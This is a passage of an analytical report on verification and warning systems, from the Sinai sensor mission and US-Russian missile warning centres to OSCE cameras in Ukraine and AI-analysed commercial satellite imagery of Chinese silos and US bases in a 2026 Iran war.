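| American flights over the Sinai | United States | Both, after Americans had interpreted and filtered the pictures | Some, against fixed positions |
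| Colorado warning centre, 1999–2000 | United States | American and Russian officers together | Little |
| Moscow warning centre, agreed in 2000 but never opened | Each country its own | Almost at once, "if possible" | Could expose gaps in a rival's warning system |
| Cameras and drones in eastern Ukraine, 2014–2022 | An international organisation | Both through daily reports, with live pictures officially for neither | High, if an army obtained the live pictures |

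### Sensors in the Sinai passes

After the wars of 1967 and 1973, Israel held the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes for tanks across Egypt's Sinai desert, and Egypt wanted them back. Israel's defence minister, Shimon Peres, feared another surprise attack like the one in 1973. He said Israel needed 12 hours' warning and would get only six under the withdrawal plan of March 1975, according to *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni 1998), a study from the American weapons laboratory Sandia.

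Under the agreement both countries signed that September, Israel left the passes and UN troops patrolled a buffer zone around them. Up to 200 American civilians would watch for intruders. Israel kept its electronic listening station at one end of the Giddi Pass, and the United States paid $13 million for an Egyptian station at the other end. American officials checked who and what entered the two stations, but neither country had to share what its station picked up.

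The American system began operating on 22 February 1976 and covered about 620 square kilometres with 200 to 300 sensors. Most were seismic and, in the dry soil, could detect a vehicle 500 metres away and a person 50 metres away. Crews set them in rows of three leading away from the road, so that a heavy vehicle, which shakes the ground farther out, set off more of them than a light one. Other sensors detected sound, metal, or the pressure of wheels on a buried cable.

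If an Israeli truck strayed into the zone at night, the sensors sent a radio signal to the nearest watch station, where a recorder marked the signal on a strip of paper. The two people on duty estimated the truck's speed and direction from the marks, then looked for it through a night-vision scope. If the truck had no permission to be there, they radioed the base camp, where an American diplomat signed a report. Several teletype machines then sent the same text to Egypt, Israel and the UN simultaneously.

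A report could arrive within five minutes of a violation, according to the CIA's *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, an official history of the project. The Americans had wanted to send alerts only to the two stations in the buffer zone, but both armies insisted on direct lines to their defence ministries. Five minutes was fast enough to warn of tanks, because a column moving at 20 kilometres an hour would have needed about an hour and a quarter to drive through the 25-kilometre Giddi Pass.

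### Ninety violations

The sensors went off about 200 times a day, usually because of an authorized vehicle or aircraft, but sometimes because of earth tremors, jogging UN soldiers or grazing camels. Rodents gnawed the electrical connections for the salt left by the technicians' hands, until the technicians started wearing gloves.

By the time the system closed in January 1980, the mission had reported 90 violations. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt, and the rest involved 19 unidentified aircraft and two cases of unidentified people. At 200 activations a day, there was roughly one violation for every 3,200 activations. The sensors would have been useless as an automatic alarm, but observers could use them to decide where to look.

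The sensors reached the Israeli line but stopped about eight kilometres short of the Egyptian one, so an Egyptian patrol could cross into the buffer zone without setting them off. The lopsided count therefore does not show that Israel cheated more. All 90 violations were minor. Israel made a more serious complaint about an area the sensors did not cover, accusing Egypt of keeping 16 battalions in the Sinai, twice the permitted number, according to JTA's *Egyptian Violations of Sinai Accord Viewed as Technical Ones*. Even so, Israel's defence ministry called the Egyptian violations technical.

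The mission also prevented some misunderstandings. Early on, Israeli target practice and Egyptian blasting at a building site each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed. The Americans explained the noise, and the two armies later began announcing such activities in advance through the mission.

### What an attacker could have learned

The ground sensors covered an area where neither army could keep combat troops, so their reports contained almost no targets. An army that attacked through the passes would have set off the sensors and alerted its enemy. Before work began, Israel asked the Americans to put the western sensors closer to the Egyptian lines. The Americans refused because they wanted the system only to warn of movement into the passes.

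The equipment was ordinary and unclassified, and its radio signals were not encrypted. The operators destroyed the paper records after 30 days unless an incident was still open, which left little to analyse years later. Congress also barred serving military and intelligence staff from running the system. A CIA official did sit on the board that advised the mission, but there is no sign of the kind of eavesdropping that discredited UNSCOM.

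American reconnaissance flights every seven to ten days were more sensitive. They covered the zones next to the buffer, where each side could keep up to 8,000 soldiers and 75 tanks. American experts interpreted the photographs, and Vannoni writes that the United States filtered the results before giving them to Egypt, Israel and the UN. UN inspectors used these results to decide which units to visit.

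Filtering the data kept some useful detail from a possible attacker, but it also meant that neither Egypt nor Israel could tell what the Americans had left out. Each could check some of the data with its own aircraft, which the agreement allowed to fly as far as the middle of the buffer zone.

### Why both armies accepted it

Egypt recovered territory, and Israel gained a warning system run by a country it trusted. UN troops had left the Sinai in 1967 because Egypt told them to, and Israel doubted they would stay in another crisis. Both governments also kept their own listening stations and aircraft, so neither had to depend on American reports for its survival.

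The Americans' presence probably mattered more than their sensors, because an attacking army would have had to drive past American civilians. The Pentagon had advised that the system could work with far fewer people and no watch stations, but the United States kept the people because it wanted a visible presence. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977), which Vannoni quotes, described the surveillance as of secondary importance.

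The official history describes research on sensors that would distinguish people, wheeled vehicles and tracked vehicles by comparing their signals with stored patterns. AI can now do much of this sorting, and the history already predicted that technology would cut the size of a monitoring force by half or more. In the Sinai, such a cut would have saved money but removed some of the people whose presence discouraged an attack.

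Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who commanded the UN force, thought the Americans added very little security, watched only a tiny part of the desert and used "surprisingly modest and old-fashioned" equipment. Vannoni answers that the passes were the most important part, and that simple sensors were easier to trust because a more advanced system would have made both armies suspect spying. Vannoni's argument about trust is stronger, but no army tried to force the passes in those four years, so the system's value in a real attack remains unknown.

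Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979. After the sensors were shut down, the same American mission inspected both sides' remaining forces in the Sinai. It photographed the permitted bases from low-flying aircraft, then sent small teams, each with an officer from the inspected country, to count soldiers and weapons by hand. It recorded 29 minor violations before Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982, when a new multinational force took over.

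### The Norwegian rocket

A missile attack leaves much less time to respond than a tank attack. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It resembled a Trident, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry, and Russian nuclear forces went on high alert before deciding it was harmless, according to the Clinton Library.

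The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack. The eight-minute figure is less well established than the alert itself, and other accounts omit it. According to the article, both countries would have six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate. It also described earlier false alarms, including one in which Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five missiles.

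A second warning system can expose a fault in the first. Suppose each country's system gives one ten-minute false alarm a year, at a random moment. If the faults are independent, the two alarms will overlap about once in 26,000 years. An officer who sees missiles on one system and nothing on the other would have good reason to suspect the equipment.

That would have helped less in 1995, because the rocket was real and a second system might have detected it too. Russian officers needed to know what kind of rocket it was and where it was going, so a useful exchange would have to include more than the fact of a launch.

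### Side by side in Colorado

President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share warning data. Russia pulled out the following March, when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and rejoined in September 1999 after American pressure, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. By then the deadline was less than four months away, because many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and officials worried that the change to 2000 might make a warning system falsely report an attack.

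The United States and Russia opened a temporary centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado on 30 December 1999 and planned to run it until 15 January. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military interpreters. Russian commanders could call the room on a secure telephone if their own system failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*.

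All the electronic data came from the United States. For each missile with a range of at least 500 kilometres, the crews were to receive seven facts:

- the time and place of launch;
- the direction of flight;
- the expected time and place of impact;
- the type of rocket;
- whether there was one missile or several.

Russia refused to supply its own electronic data, though it could pass on information by telephone. It also showed no interest in inviting American officers to its missile command centres over the New Year.

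Nothing unexpected happened. The centre detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russian forces fired during their war in the breakaway republic of Chechnya. The Scuds were below the range limit, so the Russian officers also got a hint of how closely the United States was watching that war. The officers showed over the two weeks that they could work together, but there was no false alarm to test whether Moscow would believe American data in an emergency.

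### The plan for Moscow

On 4 June 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), each would contribute data from its own satellites and radars, and American and Russian officers would run the centre together. The data would first cover the two countries' launches of long-range and submarine-launched missiles and nearly all their space launches. It would later cover their other missiles, and then missiles from other countries flying towards either of them.

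The reports would contain much the same facts as those in Colorado. The launch position would be accurate to one minute of latitude and longitude, or less than two kilometres, and the direction would be in whole degrees. Rounding the direction by half a degree moves the predicted path by about 50 kilometres after a flight of 8,000 kilometres. The reports would therefore be precise enough to distinguish a missile heading for Moscow from one heading for the Arctic, but not to show which silo it might hit.

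Under the agreement, each government would process its data before sharing them, and the reports would not name the sensor. The governments would deliver the data in near real time "if possible", which did not guarantee that both sides would see everything at the same moment. The data were confidential, so other countries could not use them without permission.

This exchange would have done little to help either side find hidden weapons, because it covered missiles only after launch. But it could have shown an attacker where the other side's warning system was likely to miss launches. Suppose the United States test-fires ten missiles in the Atlantic and ten in the Pacific, and Russia reports all the Pacific launches but only three of the Atlantic ones. Even if the reports didn't name the sensors, the United States would learn that Russia was more likely to miss an attack from the Atlantic.

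Russia's warning satellites had deteriorated since the Soviet collapse, and some analysts told the Los Angeles Times that Russia was reluctant to share data because it feared revealing how badly.

### Would Moscow have believed the data?

Geoffrey Forden, an MIT researcher, argued that the centre would fail because Russian officers would not rely on American information when tensions were high. Fox News reported from a seminar in 2001 that he wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own warning system instead.

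His objection has force because shared data are far less reassuring when the sender could easily falsify them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radar alarm leaves Russian officers thinking there is a 1 per cent chance of a real attack, and the American data show no launch. If they think an attacking United States would manage to falsify the data nine times out of ten, their estimate of the chance of attack falls only to about 0.9 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent if they think it would manage this one time in ten.

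The Sinai mission had an easier task because neither army feared an attack by the Americans who ran the sensors. In Moscow, each side would have had to accept reassurance from the country it suspected of attacking. Forden's alternative avoids that problem and would not have required Russia to reveal its blind spots through a daily exchange. But Americans helping to repair the system would presumably have learned its weaknesses too.

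### What stopped the centre

The first obstacle was that Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction work. American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects. In 2006 the two countries settled similar disputes over a more contentious project, which raised hopes for the centre.

By then the United States and Russia also disagreed about missile defence. In April 2007 two Russian officials said Moscow would lose interest in the centre if the United States put ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. They did not want to reveal sensitive details of Russia's warning system to a country that was building missile defences nearby.

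U.S. and Russian lawyers were still negotiating legal terms for the data exchange center in June 2008. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes them discussing who would pay if a drunken visitor smashed the computers or someone had an accident in the car park. The Russian negotiators provisionally accepted that the two governments would not sue each other, but wanted American contractors to buy insurance and be subject to Russian law.

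The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames disputes over tax and liability for the failure to build the centre. These disputes are well documented, but they seem too small to explain eight years of delay, since the two governments had solved similar ones elsewhere. More probably, neither government wanted the centre enough to make concessions, and the dispute over missile defence gave Russia a stronger reason to hold back.

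Recent work has focused more on each country's own warning system. After talks with nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025, the American foundation NTI called on all of them in *Support for Space Security and Stability* to strengthen their safeguards against false warnings, possibly through internal reviews. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI in early warning could give leaders more time to decide by speeding up analysis, but could also report an attack that does not exist.

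In a joint centre, AI could compare the two countries' reports and point out where they disagree. But with only seven processed facts per launch, it would have little data to analyse. With raw sensor data, it could look for faults and recognise familiar false alarms, but a rival could also learn from that data how the sensors work and what they miss.

### Cameras on a live front line

In eastern Ukraine, monitors watched two armies that were still shooting at each other. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent unarmed civilian monitors there in March 2014. They reported on the fighting between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists, and later on the ceasefires agreed in Minsk.

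At first the monitors could see little at night or in dangerous areas. They began flying drones in October 2014 (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*) and were using satellite images by early 2015 (Neukirch). By 2021 the mission had about 50 drones and 27 fixed cameras and was testing acoustic sensors. IPI Global Observatory (2021) reports that this equipment recorded most ceasefire violations, which mainly happened at night, when the monitors did not patrol.

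The OSCE controlled the sensors and kept the raw pictures. Its staff studied drone footage first at a local base and then in Kyiv, according to an OSCE profile of one of its drone operators. The mission's deputy head, Alexander Hug, told Interfax (2016) that the camera footage was sent in encoded form and remained the organisation's property. Both sides could read the monitors' observations in the daily reports, but neither was supposed to get a live feed.

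This delay made the information less useful, both militarily and as a warning. Unlike Egypt and Israel, an army that came under fire at night did not get a signed report within five minutes. *Analysis for Peace*, a study of UN and OSCE monitoring, concludes that both organisations need better ways to share information with the warring parties. Faster sharing would be risky, though, because a picture of a gun position is most useful to the enemy's artillery in the first few minutes.

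A camera in the Sinai passes mostly showed an empty road, while one near Donetsk could show soldiers within range of enemy guns. A live camera at the gate of a mobile missile base would be more like the one near Donetsk.

### Interference and accusations

Armed men repeatedly damaged the equipment, and people shot at the drones and jammed them. In August 2017, small-arms fire hit a new thermal camera at a water plant between the two sides, according to the OSCE's *Spot Report by the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine (SMM)*. Ukrinform's *OSCE condemns destruction of equipment necessary for SMM work in Donbas* reports damage in June 2020 to a camera at Shyrokyne, on the government side. In July 2021 the OSCE (2021) found a bullet hole in one of its cameras at the Oktiabr mine, in separatist territory, but the hole did not show who had fired or why.

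The best-documented attempt to exploit the equipment took place at the same mine three months earlier. On 14 April 2021 a senior separatist asked to put a camera on the OSCE's mast, on a 50-metre tower, and the mission refused. The OSCE reported that three nights later its own camera filmed two men in military-style clothing at the mast, and that two objects that looked like cameras appeared there. This is good evidence that someone used the mast without permission, but it doesn't show that anyone gained access to the OSCE's own images.

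Both sides accused the mission of helping the enemy. In UNIAN's *OSCE tower camera reveals movement of ATO forces to militants* (ATO was Ukraine's name for its military operation), a Ukrainian journalist complained that one camera might show the faces of Ukrainian soldiers but could not pick up separatist tanks 3,500 metres away. He said the signal went to OSCE offices in several cities, including separatist-held Donetsk, and that Hug could not guarantee that separatists would not get it. He described a weakness in the system but did not prove that there had been a leak.

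Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and then blocked an extension of the OSCE mission's mandate, which expired on 31 March. In April, separatist authorities said they had detained local mission staff, two of them on suspicion of treason. According to TASS, they also said the Ukrainian army had used the mission's cameras to follow their forces and correct artillery fire. Their leader was unsure whether this had been deliberate and said investigators would have to look into it.

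StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, replied that the cameras could not record at long range and that correcting artillery fire would have required drones. This makes the accusation less likely for distant targets, but a short-range camera could still have shown troops close to it. The separatists would need evidence that the pictures had reached Ukrainian gunners to prove the accusation, while the mission would have found it very hard to prove that the gunners had never received them.

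## Commercial satellite images analysed by AI

Commercial satellite companies do not ask the watched country for permission, and governments, journalists and hobbyists can all buy their images. Armed men in eastern Ukraine could shoot at the OSCE's cameras, and Russia could end the mission, but neither could stop a company from photographing the same ground from orbit.

### How researchers found China's silo fields

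For decades China had only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. In 2021 independent researchers discovered that it was building 320 new missile silos.

*Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, came across a short video of a military exercise from Chinese state television and matched details in it to commercial satellite images. He found a previously unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where China was building new types of silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites.

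Within a month, Korda and others had also used the domes to find three more fields in northern China, with room for 320 silos in total. That is more than twice as many silos as Russia operates and about 130 fewer than the United States has. A single dome could well have another use, such as covering a tennis court, but these fields averaged more than 100 silos each.

Software could now help with such a search even if the builders hid the silos better. Analysts can compare two radar images of the same ground to detect changes too small to see in a photograph. Korda shows a site where only a road is visible in an ordinary image, but the radar comparison shows that something, possibly heavy vehicles, has disturbed its surface.

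### Did publication calm anyone?

The images showed how many silos China was building, but not how many missiles it would put in them. If China filled all 320 with missiles carrying three warheads each, the silos would hold 960 warheads. If it copied the American MX plan, which would have hidden one missile among every 23 shelters, it would need only 14 missiles. Analysts can use the same images to support either estimate, depending on what they assume about China's plans.

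There is some evidence that publication helped. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the finds, so the public debate could start from an agreed number of silos. Korda writes that diplomats find independent estimates useful because they can discuss them with other governments without revealing secrets. He also credits such estimates with opening debate in countries as closed as China. He has an interest in saying so, but the estimates have a good record. In 2010 Kristensen and a colleague put the US stockpile at 5,100 warheads shortly before the government announced the actual figure of 5,113.

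The discovery also fed fears. Strategic Command said it confirmed a threat it had been warning about, and hundreds of news outlets covered it. Korda himself writes that the silos indicated an "exponential increase" in China's arsenal, but a count of silos alone can't establish that.

Publication probably affected military planners less than it affected politicians and the public, because the planners had their own satellites. For the same reason, it gave the United States little help with targeting. China could have narrowed the range of guesses by declaring how many silos it meant to fill.

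### MizarVision's pictures of American bases

Aircraft and air defence batteries do move, so a recent picture of them is more useful to an attacker. In February 2026, as the United States gathered forces for its war with Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision began posting satellite images of those forces on social media, labelled with the types of aircraft and weapons.

MizarVision is a private company in Hangzhou, founded in 2021, and the Chinese government owns 5.5 per cent of it. It has no satellites. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the company holds a certificate that suppliers to the Chinese military need. The table draws on the aviation news site FlightGlobal and on *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran* (Zwartz and Calderwood, 2026),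 a report for Australia's public broadcaster.

| Date | What MizarVision posted |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Patriot air defence systems at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia |
| 26 February | Two American aircraft carriers, and fighters, tankers and transport aircraft on the island of Diego Garcia |
| 27 February | Eleven F-22 fighters at Ovda air base in Israel, and dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan |
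| 28 February, the day the war began | Patriot batteries around al-Udeid air base in Qatar |

At Prince Sultan, the labels identified seven E-3s, large radar aircraft used to direct air battles. The company posted images of that base at least six times in the week before the war. It kept posting during the fighting, and its posts included assessments of damage from Iranian strikes, according to Asia Times.

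### How it made the labels

MizarVision runs object-recognition software on images from other companies' satellites and combines the results with the radio signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. On 28 February, for example, it tracked an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier Abraham Lincoln was operating, and suggested that the aircraft was protecting the ship.

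AI's share of the work varied, and MizarVision had a commercial reason to exaggerate it. In one report, the company tried to infer the routes of American bombers, which seldom broadcast their positions, from the movements of the tankers that refuel them. Wang, in *How a Chinese company said it used AI*, found it unclear what AI had contributed. An analyst with a flight-tracking website and a list of bombed sites could have attempted much the same analysis.

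The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. The Economist's *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort* (2026) says some looked "questionable". The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, said it could not verify the company's claims. Michael Dahm, a former American naval intelligence officer, told The Economist that publishing the labels may have improved them. Experts publicly pointed out mistakes, such as those about what the radar of an American THAAD missile defence battery looks like, and the company's engineers could use the corrections to train the software.

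### Whose satellites took the pictures?

MizarVision said only that it used both Western and Chinese suppliers. Hu Bo, a maritime strategist at Peking University, told the newsletter Pekingnology that he was "100% sure" the pictures of American forces did not come from Chinese satellites. He had compared the time and viewing angle of the images with published satellite orbits, and he thought they were too sharp for China's satellites.

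His argument from the satellites' orbits is stronger than his argument from the sharpness of the images. The Economist reports that one Chinese commercial satellite takes pictures as sharp as those of Vantor, a leading American company, so sharpness alone does not rule out a Chinese source.

In April the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Pentagon that the likely source was Airbus, the European aerospace company. His evidence included a 48-hour simulation of when each of four Airbus satellites was in range of Prince Sultan, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight. At least one satellite met all three conditions during two periods of about ten hours each.

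Those periods cover most of the daylight on two February days, so the simulation would have implicated Airbus for almost any daytime picture of the base. It shows only that Airbus could have taken this one. Airbus replied that the letter contained many inaccuracies. Planet Labs, an American satellite company, checked the wartime posts and said the images were not its own, while Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese buyers. But an image can pass through several resellers, so a company's customer list does not show who ends up with its pictures.

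### Did the pictures help Iran?

A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Zwartz and Calderwood that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were monitoring the posts, and that the labels would have helped them decide which targets mattered most. A second US government source confirmed that a classified assessment had reached this conclusion. China's foreign ministry replied that the images came from open sources and reflected routine market practice.

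The timing of Iran's attacks looks suspicious. Iran attacked Prince Sultan Air Base less than 48 hours after the 27 February post, fatally wounding an American service member. On 27 March it hit the base again, destroying an E-3 and damaging at least five KC-135 tankers. MizarVision had labelled both types of aircraft there.

But the base had been an obvious target for years, and the United States chose when to start the war. The February labels were also a month old by the second attack. MizarVision had posted newer images by then, but the House Select Committee on China did not show that Iran used any of them to aim a missile.

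Iran had other sources too. According to a Financial Times analysis described by The Maritime Executive, a Chinese-built satellite called TEE-01B passed over several American bases before Iran struck them and again afterwards to photograph the damage. Russia reportedly supplied satellite images as well. Iran hardly needed a satellite to identify buildings. In *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, Vandermeersch (2026) found that Google Maps labelled the headquarters and the gym at Camp Buehring in Kuwait, both of which Iran destroyed, and that reviews of the gym showed when it was busiest.

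Iranian officers therefore probably looked at MizarVision's posts, but there is no public proof that a post made any particular strike possible. The US government's wording reflects some of this uncertainty. On 8 May it sanctioned MizarVision for having "published open-source images", according to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet*. Another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, was sanctioned for providing satellite images to Iran, according to the US government broadcaster VOA.

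*From Imagery to Targeting* (2026), published on *Articles of War*, a blog of the US military academy at West Point, makes a similar distinction in law. It argues that a satellite company's employees generally remain protected civilians when they publish images for everyone. They may lose that protection while they send an army targeting information for a specific attack. The distinction makes sense for assigning blame, but an Iranian missile crew could use a public image just as well as a private one if it arrived in time.

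### How good is the software?

According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

If seven aircraft are on a runway and the software has a 60 per cent chance of naming each correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting all seven right is about 3 per cent (0.6^7). For the human analysts, at 84 per cent per aircraft, the chance is about 30 per cent (0.84^7). Image recognition has improved since 2024, and an E-3, which has a large radar dish on its back, is easier to recognise than most military objects. An attacker can also tolerate some wrong labels, because a tanker marked as a transport aircraft is still worth hitting.

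Detecting an object is often easier than identifying it. Dahm describes how to do both with cheap images, using one sharp image to identify the aircraft at a base and frequent coarse ones to count how many are still there. "You may not be able to tell what the dots are," he says, "but each is presumably an aircraft." At three metres per pixel, a 46-metre E-3 is about 15 pixels long, which is enough to see whether its parking place is empty.

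Construction is even easier to detect, because it goes on for months and software can compare many images of the same place. This method would have worked well on the silo fields once people had identified the domes.

Rare weapons are harder for the software to recognise because it has fewer examples to learn from. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which describes the test in which a program was right only a quarter of the time, points out that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly make up for the shortage with artificial images.

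A good overall score can hide this weakness. Suppose a program is tested on 1,000 pictures of American aircraft and 20 of Chinese missile launchers. If it gets 95 per cent of the aircraft right but only half the launchers, its overall score is still 94 per cent. Anyone using it to watch China would need a separate score for Chinese launchers, preferably on Chinese terrain and in different seasons. Sara Al-Sayed, a researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists, is studying how such biases in training data could distort what governments conclude about each other's nuclear forces.

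Decoys, camouflage and doctored pictures can also deceive image analysis, whether software or a person does it.

### What a delay protects

In response to the war, Planet first delayed its images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours, then extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images of these areas taken since about 8 March. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to do this voluntarily, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Planet also said it would still release some images case by case. Vantor said it was applying its own rules, and other companies said the government had not contacted them, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*.

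How much a delay protects depends on what is in the picture. The table gives a rough assessment of a 14-day delay.

| Subject | How long a picture stays accurate | Effect on an attacker | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo or headquarters | Years | Almost none | Almost none |
| Damage from an air strike | Weeks or months | Slows the decision to strike again | Learns of it two weeks late |
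| Parked aircraft or air defence battery | Hours or days | Removes most of the value | Small |
| Missile launcher on the road | Minutes | Removes nearly all the value | Small |

Delaying the release of commercial satellite images looks like a good tradeoff for nuclear forces. Researchers could still have found China's silo fields with two-week-old images, but an attacker could not have used those images to hit a moving launcher.

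Predictable parking weakens the protection, though. If a base has 60 parking places for large aircraft but crews always put their seven radar aircraft in the same ten, an attacker with an old picture can aim at ten places instead of 60. The base can fix this by parking the aircraft elsewhere. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave a similar answer when reporters asked about countries passing intelligence to Iran: "We're aware of it and ultimately we move things around."

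A short delay also works less well in a long war. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis told reporters that the usual delay of 24 or 48 hours was never meant for a conflict lasting weeks or months. Iran was firing repeated waves of missiles, so even delayed images of the damage could help it plan the next attack. Such images matter less for a nuclear first strike, which has to succeed the first time.

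Blurring the pictures is an alternative to delaying them. Images at three-metre resolution would show the construction of a large silo field but make it hard to tell a Patriot launcher from a lorry. Dahm's method gets around such a limit if the attacker already has one sharp picture of the base. A resolution limit therefore works best when sharp images are also delayed, and it is more effective at hiding objects that arrive after the last sharp picture was taken.

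### Who lost sight of the war

An indefinite hold restricts the public much more than a two-week delay does. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the restrictions made it difficult or impossible to assess Iran's strikes on American bases. Iranian news agencies, meanwhile, had been publishing sharp satellite images of the damage since the war began, and the Post confirmed that 109 of them were authentic.

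American reporters therefore had to rely partly on pictures chosen by Iran. Authentic pictures can still mislead, because a government can publish pictures of the missiles that hit and leave out those that missed. IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage* reports that BBC Verify later combined images from several countries' companies and found at least 20 damaged American sites, far more than Washington had acknowledged. By July, newly released Planet images showed damage to Iranian military sites, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026). A government that is both a party to the war and one of a company's largest customers has an obvious interest in which pictures come out first.

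The main objection to any such restriction is that buyers could turn to rival sellers. China has more than 640 remote-sensing satellites, and one Dubai distributor advertises Chinese images as needing no American export licence. Chang Guang, which runs China's largest fleet, can photograph the same place up to 40 times a day, according to Chinese state media, or every 36 minutes on average. It hopes to cut the interval to ten minutes. Earlier American sanctions on such companies have had little visible effect. Spacety, which has been under sanctions for three years, recently raised $190 million.

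In the Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried, Bill Greer, co-founder of a nonprofit satellite service, said that Iran was still getting the data it needed while "the public is getting cut out". The evidence mostly supports him. Iran hit the aircraft at Prince Sultan more than two weeks after the American restrictions began. The restrictions may have prevented other strikes, but nobody has shown that they did. The public cannot fully replace the missing images with Chinese ones, because some Western researchers distrust the sellers and others get no reply from them.

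A delay in releasing commercial images would do little to prevent a first strike among the largest nuclear powers, because the United States, Russia and China have their own military satellites. The delay mainly limits smaller countries and armed groups, and only if they cannot find another seller.

*Articles of War* recommends that governments write wartime restrictions into satellite companies' licences in advance, so that companies need not improvise. American licences cannot bind a Chinese company, but China closely controls its own sellers, and Dahm is fairly confident that they do nothing the Communist Party does not want. Washington and Beijing could therefore each impose the same delay on releasing images if they agreed on one. During the Iran war, China had little reason to do so because the images showed American forces.

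## A 2025 proposal to replace inspectors with satellites

In November 2025, three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda proposed a temporary arrangement in which the United States and Russia would keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and replace nearly all on-site inspections with satellite images. Commercial satellites can photograph missile silos without permission, but the images usually show closed lids, so each country would open some of its silos for the other's satellites.

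The proposal relies on satellites largely for political reasons. Russia was refusing to let American inspectors onto its bases, and a formal treaty would need ratification. The arrangement could instead be an informal promise with no end date, which other nuclear powers could join later. A joint commission like New START's would handle complaints.

### Cooperative technical means

Under SALT and New START, each country had to avoid interfering with the other's satellites or hiding its weapons from them, but it rarely had to make those weapons easier to see. With cooperative technical means, the watched country actively helps the other side monitor it from a distance. Russia could keep every silo closed for years without interfering with American satellites, but the 2025 proposal would require it to open one when the United States asked.

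Under New START, countries already displayed scrapped weapons to satellites. A country that eliminated a bomber, for example, cut up the fuselage and left the pieces in the open for at least 60 days. Morić and Korda would extend this practice to weapons still in service, which the designers of the MX viewing ports had also intended to show to satellites.

Satellites can do part of the inspectors' job on their own. In January 2025 the US State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above New START's limits, although inspections had stopped almost five years earlier. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can reveal big violations. That is reasonable for missiles and launchers, but the State Department's statement does not rule out smaller violations.

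New silos are hard to hide. The hole for an American Minuteman silo was about 24 metres deep and 8 metres across, and digging it produced some 1,100 cubic metres of earth, or about 110 truckloads. Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers are assembled at a few plants whose locations are well known. A country that kept submarines in an underground base would have to announce each departure and show the submarine to satellites before it went to sea.

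### Opening a silo or a hatch

The United States would check from orbit whether a launcher contains a missile by picking a Russian silo and giving Russia a time window for opening it. Russia would open the hatch, an American satellite would photograph the inside, and Russia would then close the hatch. Russia could cover any equipment that the agreement did not limit. The same procedure would work for the hatches of a submarine surfaced in port. Each side would have a yearly quota of these checks.

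It is unclear whether commercial satellite images are sharp enough. Morić and Korda show an image of a submarine with open hatches, taken at 30-centimetre resolution. The five bumps visible inside the tubes could be missile canisters or just seals that keep out water. At that resolution, a tube two metres wide is only about seven pixels across.

American spy satellites capture more detail. In August 2019 President Trump posted a secret picture of a failed Iranian missile launch on Twitter. Amateur analysts compared the shadows and viewing angle in the picture with public orbital data and traced it to a satellite called USA 224. The picture had a resolution of about 10 centimetres or better. At 10 centimetres, the same tube would be 20 pixels across.

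Physics limits how much sharper the pictures can get. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is roughly

1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror

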